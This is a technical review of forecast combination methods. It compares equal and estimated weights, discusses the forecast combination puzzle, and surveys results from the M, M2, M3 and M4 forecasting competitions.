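Even with three years of monthly errors, the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 1.6. With one year, estimated weights are clearly worse on average than equal weights, whose variance is 1.048. With two years, they perform about equally well.

These weights do less damage than their range suggests. Using a weight of $w$ instead of the optimal $w^*$ increases the combined forecast's error variance by $(w-w^*)^2$ times the variance of the difference between the two errors. When the errors are highly correlated, that difference is small, so the weight is hard to estimate but a wrong weight adds little error. These effects offset each other, so estimating one weight from $n$ past errors increases the error variance by a fraction of roughly $1/n$ at any correlation.

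Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if the loss from using equal weights exceeds $1/n$. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.9 and varies how much worse the second method is.

| Worse method's error relative to the better one's | Best weight on the better method | Extra variance from equal weights | Past errors needed before estimated weights win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.2% | about 490 |
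| 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.3% | about 80 |
| 1.10 | 0.96 | 4.8% | 23 |
| 1.20 | 1.29 | 18% | 8 |

If the methods are within 2% of each other, the forecaster needs 40 years of monthly errors for estimated weights to improve on equal weights. If one is 20% worse, eight errors are enough. It is hard to know which case applies, because the forecaster has to estimate the ratio from the same few errors. These counts also assume independent errors, and at a twelve-month horizon, three years of monthly forecasts give only three errors whose forecast periods don't overlap.

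### The forecast combination puzzle

Researchers have repeatedly found that equal weights match or beat estimated weights on real data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in estimating weights from finite samples. They supported this with simulations and reexamined an earlier study by Stock and Watson, where they judged that the simple average's advantage had "no practical significance". On this view, the puzzle arose partly because researchers took small differences too seriously.

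Claeskens and colleagues formalized the argument. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary from sample to sample. This adds variance, and if the weights are correlated with the forecasts, the combination can be biased even when its members are unbiased. The estimated combination is therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even a single member.

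They tested this on series of 30 simulated observations, in which each value depended on the previous two. One method forecast the next value from the latest observation, and the other from the observation before that. Across a million repetitions, when the two methods were equally accurate, Bates-Granger weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights. The $1/n$ rule predicts an increase of 3.6% for the 28 past errors used to estimate the weights.

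In a second design, the methods differed in accuracy. When one method's typical error was 50% larger than the other's, Bates-Granger weights cut the variance by 16%. The paper describes estimated weights as generally better in this design, but in its figures Bates-Granger weights did worse than equal weights in seven of the thirteen settings.

### How much the best weights could gain

Estimation error can explain why equal weights beat estimated ones only if the best weights would improve little on equal weights even if they were known exactly. Elliott made this argument in 2011, and Elliott and Liao (2025) extended it in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*. They calculate that, in the most favourable case, estimating weights for $m$ members from $T$ past periods adds $(m-1)/T$ of the error variance. For three members and 36 past errors, that is 5.6%.

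A pool of ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS could easily offer less than this. Suppose each model has an error variance of 1, ETS and ARIMA errors have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with STL-ETS errors. The best weights are 0.27 on ETS, 0.27 on ARIMA and 0.47 on STL-ETS. They reduce the variance of the combined forecast's error by only 0.7%, from 0.900 with equal weights to 0.893. Estimated weights would need about 270 past errors to recover that difference.

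Elliott and Liao compared optimal weights with the simple average on the GDP forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. The optimal weights necessarily beat the simple average in every group on the data used to estimate them. On new data, the simple average did better in about half of the groups.

They then simulated forecasters with similar accuracy and positively correlated errors, like those in the survey, drawing the correlations at random and requiring the best weights to be non-negative. With four to eight forecasters, equal weights were usually less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven, estimating the weights from 100 periods led to a 6% loss, which was larger than nearly all of the possible gains. With 200 periods, the loss still exceeded 90% of them.

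Restricting the weights to be non-negative matters a great deal. The table shows mean squared errors from the simulations with six members, 100 past periods, and a shared shock as large as each member's own error. The "best subset" method averages whichever group of three or more members had the smallest past error.

| Design | Simple average | Estimated weights | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, best weights non-negative | 1.454 | 1.506 | 1.486 |
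| Random correlations, negative best weights allowed | 1.497 | 1.425 | 1.488 |
| Two unrelated forecasts plus four near-copies | 1.687 | 1.578 | 1.525 |

Equal weights beat estimated weights by 3% in the first row and lose to them by 5% in the second. The survey data support the assumptions of similar accuracy and positive correlations, but neither assumption implies that the best weights are non-negative. The third row is the worst case for the simple average under these restrictions, and the best weights there drop the near-copies and average the other two forecasts. All three designs also assume that the forecasts are equally accurate. That assumption suits a panel of professionals better than automatic methods on a single series, where one method can be far worse than the others, as ETS was for take-away spending.

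### Noise from fitting the members

Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, proved that in large samples the variability in a combination's accuracy comes from fitting the member models. Estimating the weights adds none at first order, meaning in the part that shrinks most slowly as the sample grows. They present this as contradicting Claeskens and colleagues but consistent with Smith and Wallis, who tied the problem with estimated weights to finite samples.

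Both results can hold. Near the best weight, the error variance barely changes with the weight, so the increase from a small mistake in the weight shrinks like $1/n$. Software chooses each member's parameters to suit that member, not the combination, so a small mistake in them can change the combination's accuracy in proportion to its size. That effect shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so it dominates in a large sample. With 30 observations, estimating the weight still adds 3% to 4% to the error variance. The simulations by Claeskens and colleagues set the members' parameters to their true values, so they couldn't detect noise from fitting the members.

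But noise from the members also affects equal weights, so it can't explain why equal weights often win, though it does help explain why the differences in accuracy are hard to see. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations share the same members, their weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

Zischke and colleagues recommend estimating the weights and the component models' parameters together where possible, and found that this improved forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns. Joint estimation would be awkward for automatic ETS and ARIMA because the software searches for each model's form separately.

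Structural breaks are another problem for estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that when every model is wrong and the variables behind the forecasts contain breaks, methods that aim for the best weights can do worse than the simple average. A longer window doesn't necessarily help, because it can include more errors from before a break.

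### Simpler weights and constraints

Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring the correlations and weighting each method by the inverse of its past mean squared error:

$$w_i=\frac{1/\text{MSE}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{MSE}_j}.$$

In the running example, inverse-error weighting gives the better method a weight of 0.55 rather than 0.96. With 36 past errors, 95% of the estimated weights fall between about 0.48 and 0.62. The average error variance is 1.038, 1% below that of equal weights. This method loses most of the possible gain but also avoids most of the risk. In the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, inverse-error weights beat equal weights in ten of the thirteen settings with unequal methods, and they did not raise the variance by more than about 1% in either design.

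Winkler and Makridakis (1983) used real data to compare five of Bates and Granger's methods for estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. Three of the methods ignore correlations between forecast errors and base the weights on inverse squared errors. One of these uses a recent window, one discounts older errors, and one blends the result with the previous period's weights. The other two use the full covariance formula, with a window or with discounting. According to *Forecast combinations*, the methods that ignored correlations did better, both in this study and in Newbold and Granger's. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring correlations.

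Stock and Watson generalised the inverse-error rule by raising each mean squared error to a power $k$. At $k=0$ the weights are equal, at $k=1$ they follow the formula above, and as $k$ grows the weight on the method with the lowest past error approaches 100%. In the example, $k=5$ would give the better method a weight of 72%.

A forecaster can keep the full formula and restrict the weights instead. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, compare five options:

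- no constraint;
- weights that add up to one;
- each weight between 0 and 1;
- both of these together;
- squared weights that add up to one.

If the individual forecasts are unbiased, weights that add up to one keep the combination unbiased. Weights of 0.5 and 0.45, for example, would combine two accurate forecasts of a series near 500 into a forecast about 25 too low. This error would rise and fall with the series, so it would be predictable from one period to the next.

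Also requiring weights between 0 and 1 keeps the combined forecast within the range of its members. Zou and colleagues draw on an earlier result showing that, when minimising variance, this is equivalent to lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances, so it moderates extreme estimates. In the running example with 36 past errors, nearly half of the estimated weights exceed 1. Resetting those to 1, and any negative ones to 0, lowers the average variance from 1.029 to 1.014. The improvement is this large partly because the best weight, 0.96, is near the limit. The constraint would help less when the methods are nearly equally accurate, and it would do harm when the best weights are negative, as in the second row of Elliott and Liao's table.

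Another option is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones. In the first row of that table, shrinkage had almost the same error as the simple average. In the third row its error was 1.668, only 1% lower than that of the simple average and much higher than that of the best subset. Shrinkage protected against noisy weights, but in this case it also lost most of the gain.

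### Recent tests of estimated weights

Two papers from 2026 report that weights learned from past errors beat the simple average, though neither used automatic statistical methods. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, reduce the weight of any forecast far from the rest of the group and pull all the weights towards values based on past accuracy. Their method beat the benchmarks when combining competition teams' forecasts of Walmart sales and professional forecasters' macroeconomic forecasts. With only ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS in the group, its centre is uncertain, and a forecast far from the other two may cancel their shared bias.

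Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, forecast US GDP growth with sets of neural networks that differed in their settings and random starting values. One of the most successful rules selected the network with the smallest total past error and gave it all the weight, and this beat the simple average. The theoretical guarantee for this rule improves as the gap between the best network and the runner-up widens, which suggests that selection is more likely to beat averaging when one model is clearly better. The result covers one economic variable, and networks with unlucky starting values may be persistently worse in a way that ETS and ARIMA are not.

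For ETS and ARIMA, the most direct evidence comes from Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*. They simulated yearly and quarterly series as mixtures of an ETS process and an ARIMA process, with a random weight between 0 and 1 and the same shocks driving both. They trained a neural network on these series to forecast without first fitting the two models. If unequal weights can improve forecasts much, the network should learn to use them, because it was trained on a vast number of series with known weights.

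Montero-Manso and Scharth compared a network trained on a mixture of ETS and ARIMA series with an equal-weight average of two similar networks, one trained only on ETS series and the other only on ARIMA series. The mixture network had the smaller error on 50.7% of the yearly and 50.3% of the quarterly M4 series. On data from the first M competition, the figures were 48.2% for yearly series and 54.9% for quarterly ones. On tourism data, they were 59.1% for yearly series, its best result, and 52.9% for quarterly ones. The paper concludes that the gains from unequal weights are often small relative to the difficulty of estimating them. These percentages don't show how large the differences in error were, and the averaged forecasts came from neural networks rather than the usual software. Still, equal weights nearly tied with the mixture network on most of the data, even though that network was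 trained on both kinds of series.

### Weights from AICc

AICc offers a way to weight models without any past forecast errors. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s AICc and the lowest AICc in the set, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}.$$

Three ETS forms with scores of 100, 101 and 104 get weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Selection would give the first form all the weight. Kolassa (2011) combined exponential smoothing forecasts with weights from AIC, AICc and a related criterion. *Forecast combinations* reports that the results were more accurate than selecting one model with the same criterion.

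The weights also make the forecast jumps caused by selection smaller. If two ETS forms are one point apart and a new observation reverses their order, the split changes from 62–38 to 38–62, so the combined forecast moves only a quarter of the distance between their forecasts. This helps less when the scores are far apart, which is more common with long series. At a gap of ten points, the worse model's weight is under 1%.

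AICc weights can't combine ETS with ARIMA, because AICc values from the two families aren't comparable. A forecaster could use AICc weights to combine the ETS models, then average the result equally with the ARIMA and STL-ETS forecasts.

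## The first three M competitions, 1982 to 2000

Forecasters usually compare methods on large numbers of series by holding a competition. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, the standard design is for organisers to collect series, hide the last observations of each one, and ask participants to forecast them. The organisers then score every method on the same hidden values.

This is stronger evidence than the textbook examples because participants can't adjust their methods or their pools after seeing the test data, and because a large number of series reduces the effect of luck. If two methods are equally good, each should be the more accurate on half of the series. On 29 series, though, chance alone could easily give one of them anything from 32% to 68% of the wins. The range narrows to 41–59% on 111 series, 47–53% on 1,001 and 48–52% on 3,003. These ranges assume that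 the series are independent, but economic series share recessions and booms, so the real ranges are wider.

Forecasting competitions were controversial at first, as Hyndman recalls in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple ones generally beat sophisticated ones. They presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society, and the discussion there shaped the design of the M competition, named after Makridakis. The M competition used nine times as many series and had specialists run their own methods, whereas one person had run them all in the 1979 study.

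### The M competition

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported results for 24 methods on 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The organisers chose the series by quota from company, industry, national and demographic data, so they were not a random sample. They held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly one and 18 of each monthly one. A method that covered every series therefore made 13,816 forecasts, 80% of them monthly.

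Two of the 24 methods were combinations. Both used the same six members, which the table lists with the trend that each one projects.

| Member | Trend in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Single (simple) exponential smoothing | None |
| Adaptive smoothing, whose smoothing parameter changes as errors build up | None |
| Holt's method | Straight line |
| Brown's method, with one parameter for both level and slope | Straight line |
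| Holt-Winters | Straight line |
| Automatic AEP, an autoregression whose coefficients adapt over time | Depends on the coefficients |

For the first four of the six methods, the organisers divided out the seasonal pattern before fitting and multiplied it back in afterwards. "Combining A" was the simple average of the six forecasts. "Combining B" weighted them with the covariance formula that Newbold and Granger published in 1974, using percentage errors from the fitting period.

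The simple average was more accurate overall than any of the six methods it combined. The weighted average also did well, but not as well as the simple one. The organisers concluded that forecasters could reduce their errors by averaging a few methods.

The weighted version estimated its weights from one-step errors on data that the members had already fitted, although the competition scored forecasts up to 18 steps ahead. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating weights for six members from 60 past errors adds as much as 8% to the error variance. The pool also contained near-copies, which make the weights erratic. On yearly data, Holt's method and Holt-Winters are identical, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula gives no weights unless one of the two is dropped. The result therefore counts against this way of estimating weights more than against unequal weights in general.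 Two forms of unequal weights beat the simple average in Winkler and Makridakis's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983).

A simple average still works when two of its forecasts are identical, but it counts that forecast twice. On yearly data, this gave Holt's method a third of the total weight.

### Choosing a method by type of data

The competition's results were also a reason to select a method instead of averaging, because the best method depended on the data. On company data, a system by Rudolf Lewandowski had an average percentage error of 13.7%, against 18.4% for an autoregressive method by Emanuel Parzen. On macroeconomic data, Lewandowski's system had an error of 18.2% and Parzen's method 11.2%. Single exponential smoothing did poorly on yearly series, which often have strong trends, and fairly well on monthly ones.

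Makridakis and colleagues thought forecasters could do considerably better by matching the method to the type of series and the horizon than by using one method throughout. That is plausible, but the figures for Lewandowski and Parzen come from 33 company series and 35 macroeconomic ones. A forecaster would have had to rely on a small-sample ranking chosen after the results were known.

Rankings in the competition could change a lot depending on the series used. Three methods, including Box-Jenkins (ARIMA models that a specialist identifies by hand), took so long to apply that the organisers let their users forecast a subset of 111 series. The organisers reported results for the other 21 methods on both the subset and the full set of 1,001. On mean squared error, Automatic AEP was among the best methods on the full set and among the worst on the subset. Rankings on the other error measures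 were more stable.

With an average, no one has to decide whether a series is more like the ones on which Lewandowski's system did well or the ones on which Parzen's did. Clemen reports that Robert Winkler, one of the organisers, stressed in a later commentary that the combinations did well on most types of series. Clemen considers this more important than their overall rank.

The size of the simple average's advantage is harder to judge. Differences between series accounted for far more of the variation in error than differences between methods. When the organisers compared average rankings, leaving out the combinations, they found no significant overall difference between single exponential smoothing, Holt, Holt-Winters, Automatic AEP and a Bayesian method.

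### Averaging more methods

In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) studied simple averages of different numbers of forecasting methods. As they added methods, the average became more accurate and the choice of methods mattered less.

Arithmetic guarantees the direction of both results. The average of three forecasts is also the average of the three possible pairs:

$$\frac{f_1+f_2+f_3}{3}=\frac13\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}+\frac{f_1+f_3}{2}+\frac{f_2+f_3}{2}\right).$$

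The absolute error of a three-method average can't exceed the mean absolute error of its pairs, for the same reason that a pair's error can't exceed the mean error of its two members. The argument extends to any number of methods, and to the ordinary percentage error, which divides by the actual value. Larger pools therefore can't do worse when errors are averaged over every possible choice of members, so an experiment is needed only to measure the gain.

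The fall in variability also comes partly from drawing every group from the same ten methods. Two pairs drawn at random have on average 0.4 members in common, or a fifth of each pair. Two groups of eight share at least six members, so their forecasts must be similar. With all ten methods there is only one possible average, so the variability is zero.

The results are still useful to someone building a pool without knowing which methods are good, because a bad method does less harm when averaged with others than when used alone. But a larger pool isn't always better, since adding a poor method can make a good pool worse.

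A 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield, included in Clemen's review, found that combining the first two or three forecasts gave most of the improvement. Their forecasts came from people's judgements, whose errors may be less closely related than those of statistical methods.

### M2: forecasts in real time

In M2, whose results appeared in 1993, participants forecast values that did not exist yet, so no test data could leak. Companies working with the organisers provided data and background information, and participants forecast up to 15 months or 5 quarters ahead. According to University of Nicosia's *M2 competition*, the final evaluation began in April 1991, when the companies knew their figures up to December 1990. The organisers also used the competition to test whether people who knew about the business could improve on a formula. They found that the extra information helped little, although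 the statistician Chris Chatfield objected that participants still had less access to the companies than a forecaster normally would.

The combination in M2 was again an average of exponential smoothing methods. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) lists it among the benchmarks, alongside the naive forecast, the individual smoothing methods and ARIMA. The organisers drew the same main conclusions as in 1982, including that combinations were more accurate on average than the methods they combined. According to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), simple smoothing models were also more accurate than ARIMA in M2, as they had been in 1979 and in M.

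M2, however, covered only 29 series, so few that one of two equally good methods could win on two-thirds of them by luck. It is most useful as a check that the earlier results were not a product of old data, since it gives little information about the size of the gain.

### M3 and its ranking

M3 returned to hidden historical data, on a larger scale. It had 3,003 series, of which 645 were yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 at other intervals, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* gives the organisers' minimum lengths as 14 observations for yearly series, 16 for quarterly, 48 for monthly and 60 for the rest. The forecast horizons were the same as in M, with 8 periods for the "other" series.

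Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-competition*, compared 24 methods, including their own combination, the simple average of single, Holt and damped-trend exponential smoothing. They again found that the combination was more accurate overall than the methods in it.

It did not win the competition. The table shows Theta, three commercial forecasting packages and the automatic ARIMA entries. The sMAPE column has the published figures. The other two columns were recalculated later from the submitted forecasts, since MASE did not exist in 2000.

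| Entry | sMAPE | Ordinary percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro | 13.19 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 14.01 | 19.13 | 1.54 |
| Autobox, second entry | 14.41 | 18.23 | 1.51 |
| Autobox, first entry | 15.23 | 20.36 | 1.69 |
| Autobox, third entry | 15.33 | 19.31 | 1.57 |

Theta has the lowest sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX has a slightly lower ordinary percentage error. ForecastPro is second on sMAPE and third on the other two measures. The four ARIMA entries rank last on sMAPE and MASE. They are the M3 methods closest to the automatic ARIMA in this report, but they used older selection procedures.

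The automatic Box-Jenkins entry in M3 came from the ForecastPro software, restricted to ARIMA models. Its sMAPE was 6% higher than that of the unrestricted ForecastPro, which could also use other methods. A good selection procedure with a wider choice therefore beat a single model family without any averaging, which is some evidence against the view that M3 simply favoured combinations.

### Theta as an average of two forecasts

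Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos built Theta as an equal-weight average of two forecasts, although it is usually counted as a single method. The first forecast extends a straight line $\hat a+\hat b t$ fitted to the series. The second applies simple exponential smoothing to $2y_t-(\hat a+\hat b t)$, a series in which every observation is twice as far from the line as in the original.

Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that this amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a drift of half the fitted slope. The steps are short. Smoothing the second series gives twice the smoothed level of the original, $2\ell_T$, minus the smoothed value of the line. A smoothed straight line lags behind the line itself by $\hat b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ once the series is reasonably long. Averaging the two forecasts then cancels $\hat a$ and $\hat b T$ and leaves

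$$\hat y_{T+h|T}=\ell_T+\tfrac12\hat b\left(h+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right).$$

With a smoothed level of 100, a slope of 4 a period and $\alpha=0.5$, Theta's forecast 12 periods ahead is $100+2\times13=126$. This is halfway between 100, which simple exponential smoothing alone would forecast, and 152, which the same formula would give with the whole slope instead of half.

The M3 entry was a little more elaborate. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) reports that the entry used different coefficients and smoothing methods for different frequencies of data. In the paper's own tests on M3, Theta performed best at every frequency except the "other" series.

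Averages of smoothing methods may have done well partly because they project less trend than Holt's method alone. The M competition's organisers suspected that some of the sophisticated methods projected too much trend, and averaging flat and trending forecasts reduces it. Suppose single, Holt and damped smoothing all start from a level of 100 with a slope of 2 a month, and the damping factor is 0.8. Eighteen months ahead, they forecast 100, 136 and 107.9. Their average is 114.6, so it rises about 41% as much as Holt's forecast. Theta has a similar effect because it halves the slope.

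Part of the gain in these competitions may therefore have come from extrapolating less of the trend, which a single method can also do. The monthly M3 results fit this explanation. Theta's error was 9.5% lower than that of single exponential smoothing, which ignores the trend, but only 5.1% lower than that of damped smoothing. If this is right, the gain would be smaller for a pool whose ETS member can already choose a damped trend.

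### The consensus of 1989 and a challenge to it

Between M and M2, Clemen reviewed the research on combining, with an annotated bibliography of more than 200 items. He described the results as "virtually unanimous" in finding that combining improves accuracy. This held for both judgemental and statistical forecasts, and simple averages often worked reasonably well compared with more complex schemes. He wanted combining to become part of ordinary forecasting practice, with software to make it easy. He also suggested using a combination as the benchmark for other forecasts.

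Clemen described the review as a catalogue of research rather than a critical assessment. Most of the studies in it compared a combined forecast with the individual forecasts in the combination, and many proposed a way to combine forecasts. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it does make the studies' agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, compared the best single methods with the best combinations on the M3 series, judging both by their errors on the test data. On average across the series, the best single methods were as accurate as the best combinations.

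If anything, the comparison favours the combinations. Ten methods can form 1,013 different averages of two or more, so a search for the best average has many more chances to find one that did well by luck than a search for the best single method. A tie despite that advantage suggests that averaging is not inherently better than a good single method.

But Hibon and Evgeniou point out that nobody can choose a method by its errors on future data, so they also tried a simple rule for choosing in advance. The combinations the rule selected were more accurate than the single methods it selected, and their accuracy varied less. They concluded that the advantage of combining is a lower risk of ending up with a bad method. Both findings can be true because an average that only ties with the best method is still more accurate than a single method whenever the forecaster picks a worse one.

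Makridakis and colleagues correctly reported in 1982 that the simple average beat each of its members, but that result depended on which methods were averaged. If they had included one outstanding method, the average might well have lost to it, as the average of three smoothing methods lost to Theta in M3. Only the comparison with a method chosen beforehand carries over to a new data set. Someone choosing a method in 1999 could not have relied on Theta's record, because Theta had none in the earlier competitions.

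### What the competitions did not average

None of the organisers' averages combined ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS. The averages in M2 and M3 used only exponential smoothing methods, and the one in M also included a single adaptive autoregression. In M, the Box-Jenkins forecasts covered only 111 series and took a specialist more than an hour each, so including them in an average over all 1,001 series would have been impractical. By M3, software could produce ARIMA forecasts for every series, but the organisers still left them out of their average.

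It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. Adding ARIMA to a pool of smoothing methods should let more of the errors cancel in the average, but ARIMA was also less accurate than simple smoothing in all the early competitions. To find out which effect is larger, researchers had to fit automatic ETS and ARIMA to the competition series and average their forecasts, which they did only after M3.

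## The M4 competition and those after it

Several entrants in the 2018 M4 competition fitted automatic ETS and ARIMA models to all the series and combined the forecasts, which the organisers of the earlier competitions had not done. None of the entries described below used exactly ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS, but some used similar combinations.

Agathangelou and colleagues report that the M4 organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, mostly economic, financial, demographic and industrial data. Entrants had from January to May 2018 to forecast the withheld final values of each series. The University of Nicosia counts 248 participants, 50 of whom submitted forecasts for every series.

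| Frequency | Series | Periods to forecast | Shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 |

The M4 ranking used OWA, which counts each series once, but yearly series have more influence because their scaled errors are larger. *FFORMPP* (2019), a paper on predicting which methods suit a series, gives Theta's MASE as 3.37 on yearly data, 1.24 on quarterly and 0.97 on monthly. When these figures are weighted by the number of series, yearly series account for 46% of Theta's total MASE, although they are only 23% of the data. Much of the M4 ranking therefore depends on series with no seasonal pattern, for which STL-ETS is not an option.

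### The organisers' average and the single methods

The organisers' main benchmark in M4, as in M3, was the simple average of single, Holt and damped-trend exponential smoothing. They also ran automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA and Theta. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the scores for these methods.

| Method | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential smoothing | 13.09 | 0.975 |
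| Holt | 13.77 | 0.971 |
| Damped trend | 12.66 | 0.907 |
| Average of these three | 12.55 | 0.898 |
| Automatic ETS | 12.73 | 0.908 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 12.66 | 0.903 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 0.897 |

The average beat all three of its members. Its sMAPE was 4.7% below the mean of theirs, but less than 1% below that of the best member, the damped trend. Automatic ETS, which can choose any of the three members' forms or many others for each series, scored no better than a damped trend applied to every series.

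Theta tied with the average of three smoothing methods on OWA and beat it on sMAPE. A forecaster who had picked Theta after its win in M3 would have done as well with that one method as with the average.

The organisers' main finding was that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The six pure machine-learning entries all scored worse than the organisers' average. The count of 12 in 17 is weaker evidence for combining than it seems, because many entrants combined forecasts, and a popular approach will take many of the top places even if it is only slightly better. Comparing a combination with its own members is more informative, and one entry provides such comparisons in detail.

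### The leading combinations

Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, describe the entry that came sixth. It combined four automatic methods by taking the median of their forecasts:

- ETS;
- ARIMA;
- complex exponential smoothing, which can move between a flat and a trending forecast without having to choose one form;
- a version of Theta that estimates from each series how much to emphasise short-term movements, instead of using a fixed setting.

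Overall, the sMAPE of ETS was 7.1% higher than the combination's. ARIMA's was 6.7% higher, complex exponential smoothing's 8.5% higher and the Theta variant's 2.6% higher. A single member beat the combination in only two of the 48 comparisons across four members, six frequencies and two error measures. One of these was the Theta variant on yearly data, where its MASE was slightly lower than the combination's and its sMAPE was practically the same. On those series, the sMAPEs of ETS and ARIMA were 11% to 12% higher than the combination's.

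On a laptop, the four methods together took only 1.9 to 4.5 seconds per monthly series, so a company with a thousand products would need between half an hour and 75 minutes to forecast them all.

David Shaub's entry, which came seventh overall and third on yearly series, was closer still to the simple average, giving equal weights to ARIMA, Theta and TBATS (a form of exponential smoothing with sine and cosine terms). José Fiorucci and Francisco Louzada came fifth with a similar pool of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, but weighted each method by its accuracy on earlier parts of the series. Srihari Jaganathan and P. K. Prakash came fourth with another combination of statistical methods.

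The third-placed entry took more work. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, built it in four steps.

1. They sorted the series into 13 classes by frequency and, for the three largest frequencies, by whether tests found a trend or a seasonal pattern.
2. For each class, they started with a pool of naive, ETS, Theta, ARIMA and trend-regression methods. They tried removing each one, beginning with the least accurate, and put it back if the combined error on held-back data rose.
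3. For each series, they made one-step forecasts from several recent origins (10 for monthly data) and calculated each method's sMAPE.
4. They weighted most series' forecasts by the inverse square of that error, so a method with an error of 2% got a quarter of the weight of a method with an error of 1%.

Like Bates and Granger's inverse-error rule, these weights ignore the correlations between methods. The weights that lost to equal weights in the 1982 competition took those correlations into account.

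| Rank | Entry | What it combined | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | Exponential smoothing and a neural network in one model | 0.821 |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and Chorowska | A chosen pool for each class, with weights from past errors | 0.841 |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | Statistical methods | 0.842 |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | Theta, ETS and ARIMA, with weights from past errors | 0.843 |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | ETS, ARIMA, complex smoothing and a Theta variant, by median | 0.848 |
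| 7 | Shaub | ARIMA, Theta and TBATS, with equal weights | 0.860 |
| – | Organisers' average | Three smoothing methods, with equal weights | 0.898 |

Slawek Smyl of Uber won with an OWA 8.6% below the organisers' average. He led the other entries in the table by 2.4% to 4.5%. The runner-up, with an OWA of 0.838, used machine learning to weight standard methods by the features of each series.

All of these combinations beat Theta and the organisers' average by at least 4%. The first three competitions hadn't settled whether adding ARIMA to a pool of smoothing methods helps. It probably helped in M4, but the entrants also changed the smoothing methods and most of them included Theta, so ARIMA's own contribution isn't clear.

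*Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of classical and pretrained forecasting models, found a similar result for a plain average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, which had an OWA of 0.868 on a subset of M4's monthly series. On the same series, Shaub's entry scored 0.864, Smyl's 0.848, and Jaganathan and Prakash's 0.841. Theta and the organisers' average were each only 7% to 9% better than Naive2, with OWAs between 0.91 and 0.93.

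### Whether the weights helped

The table doesn't clearly favour weights estimated from past errors. Fiorucci and Louzada's OWA was 2% lower than Shaub's with a similar pool, and Pawlikowski and Chorowska's was lower still, but Petropoulos and Svetunkov came within 1% of both without estimating any weights.

Pawlikowski and Chorowska's small lead over the median may also come from their daily forecasts rather than their weighting. For a third of the daily series, they searched the whole data set for a stretch of another series that closely matched the latest observations and used what came next as the forecast, without combining methods. Most of the other daily series got a naive forecast. Their MASE on daily data was 2.64, against 3.34 for the runner-up and 3.33 for Theta. If it had been 3.3, their overall OWA would have been about 0.848, the same as the median's.

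That search would be hard to copy in a business. The M4 series ended at different dates, so a related series could contain observations from the forecast period. A company forecasting all its products from today has no such data.

Pawlikowski and Chorowska believed that choosing which methods to combine mattered most. Neither averaging every method nor averaging only the few best ever gave the lowest error on their held-back data. Including the naive forecast often improved the combination, even though it was often the worst method on its own. This is expected when a weak method's errors are not closely correlated with those of the others. Pawlikowski and Chorowska had thousands of series in most classes to learn from, far more evidence than a forecaster has when estimating weights for one series.

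### The median instead of the mean

The median of four forecasts is the mean of the middle two, so it leaves out the highest and the lowest. Petropoulos and Svetunkov chose it to limit the damage when one method fails, for example when ARIMA projects a fall and the other three project a rise.

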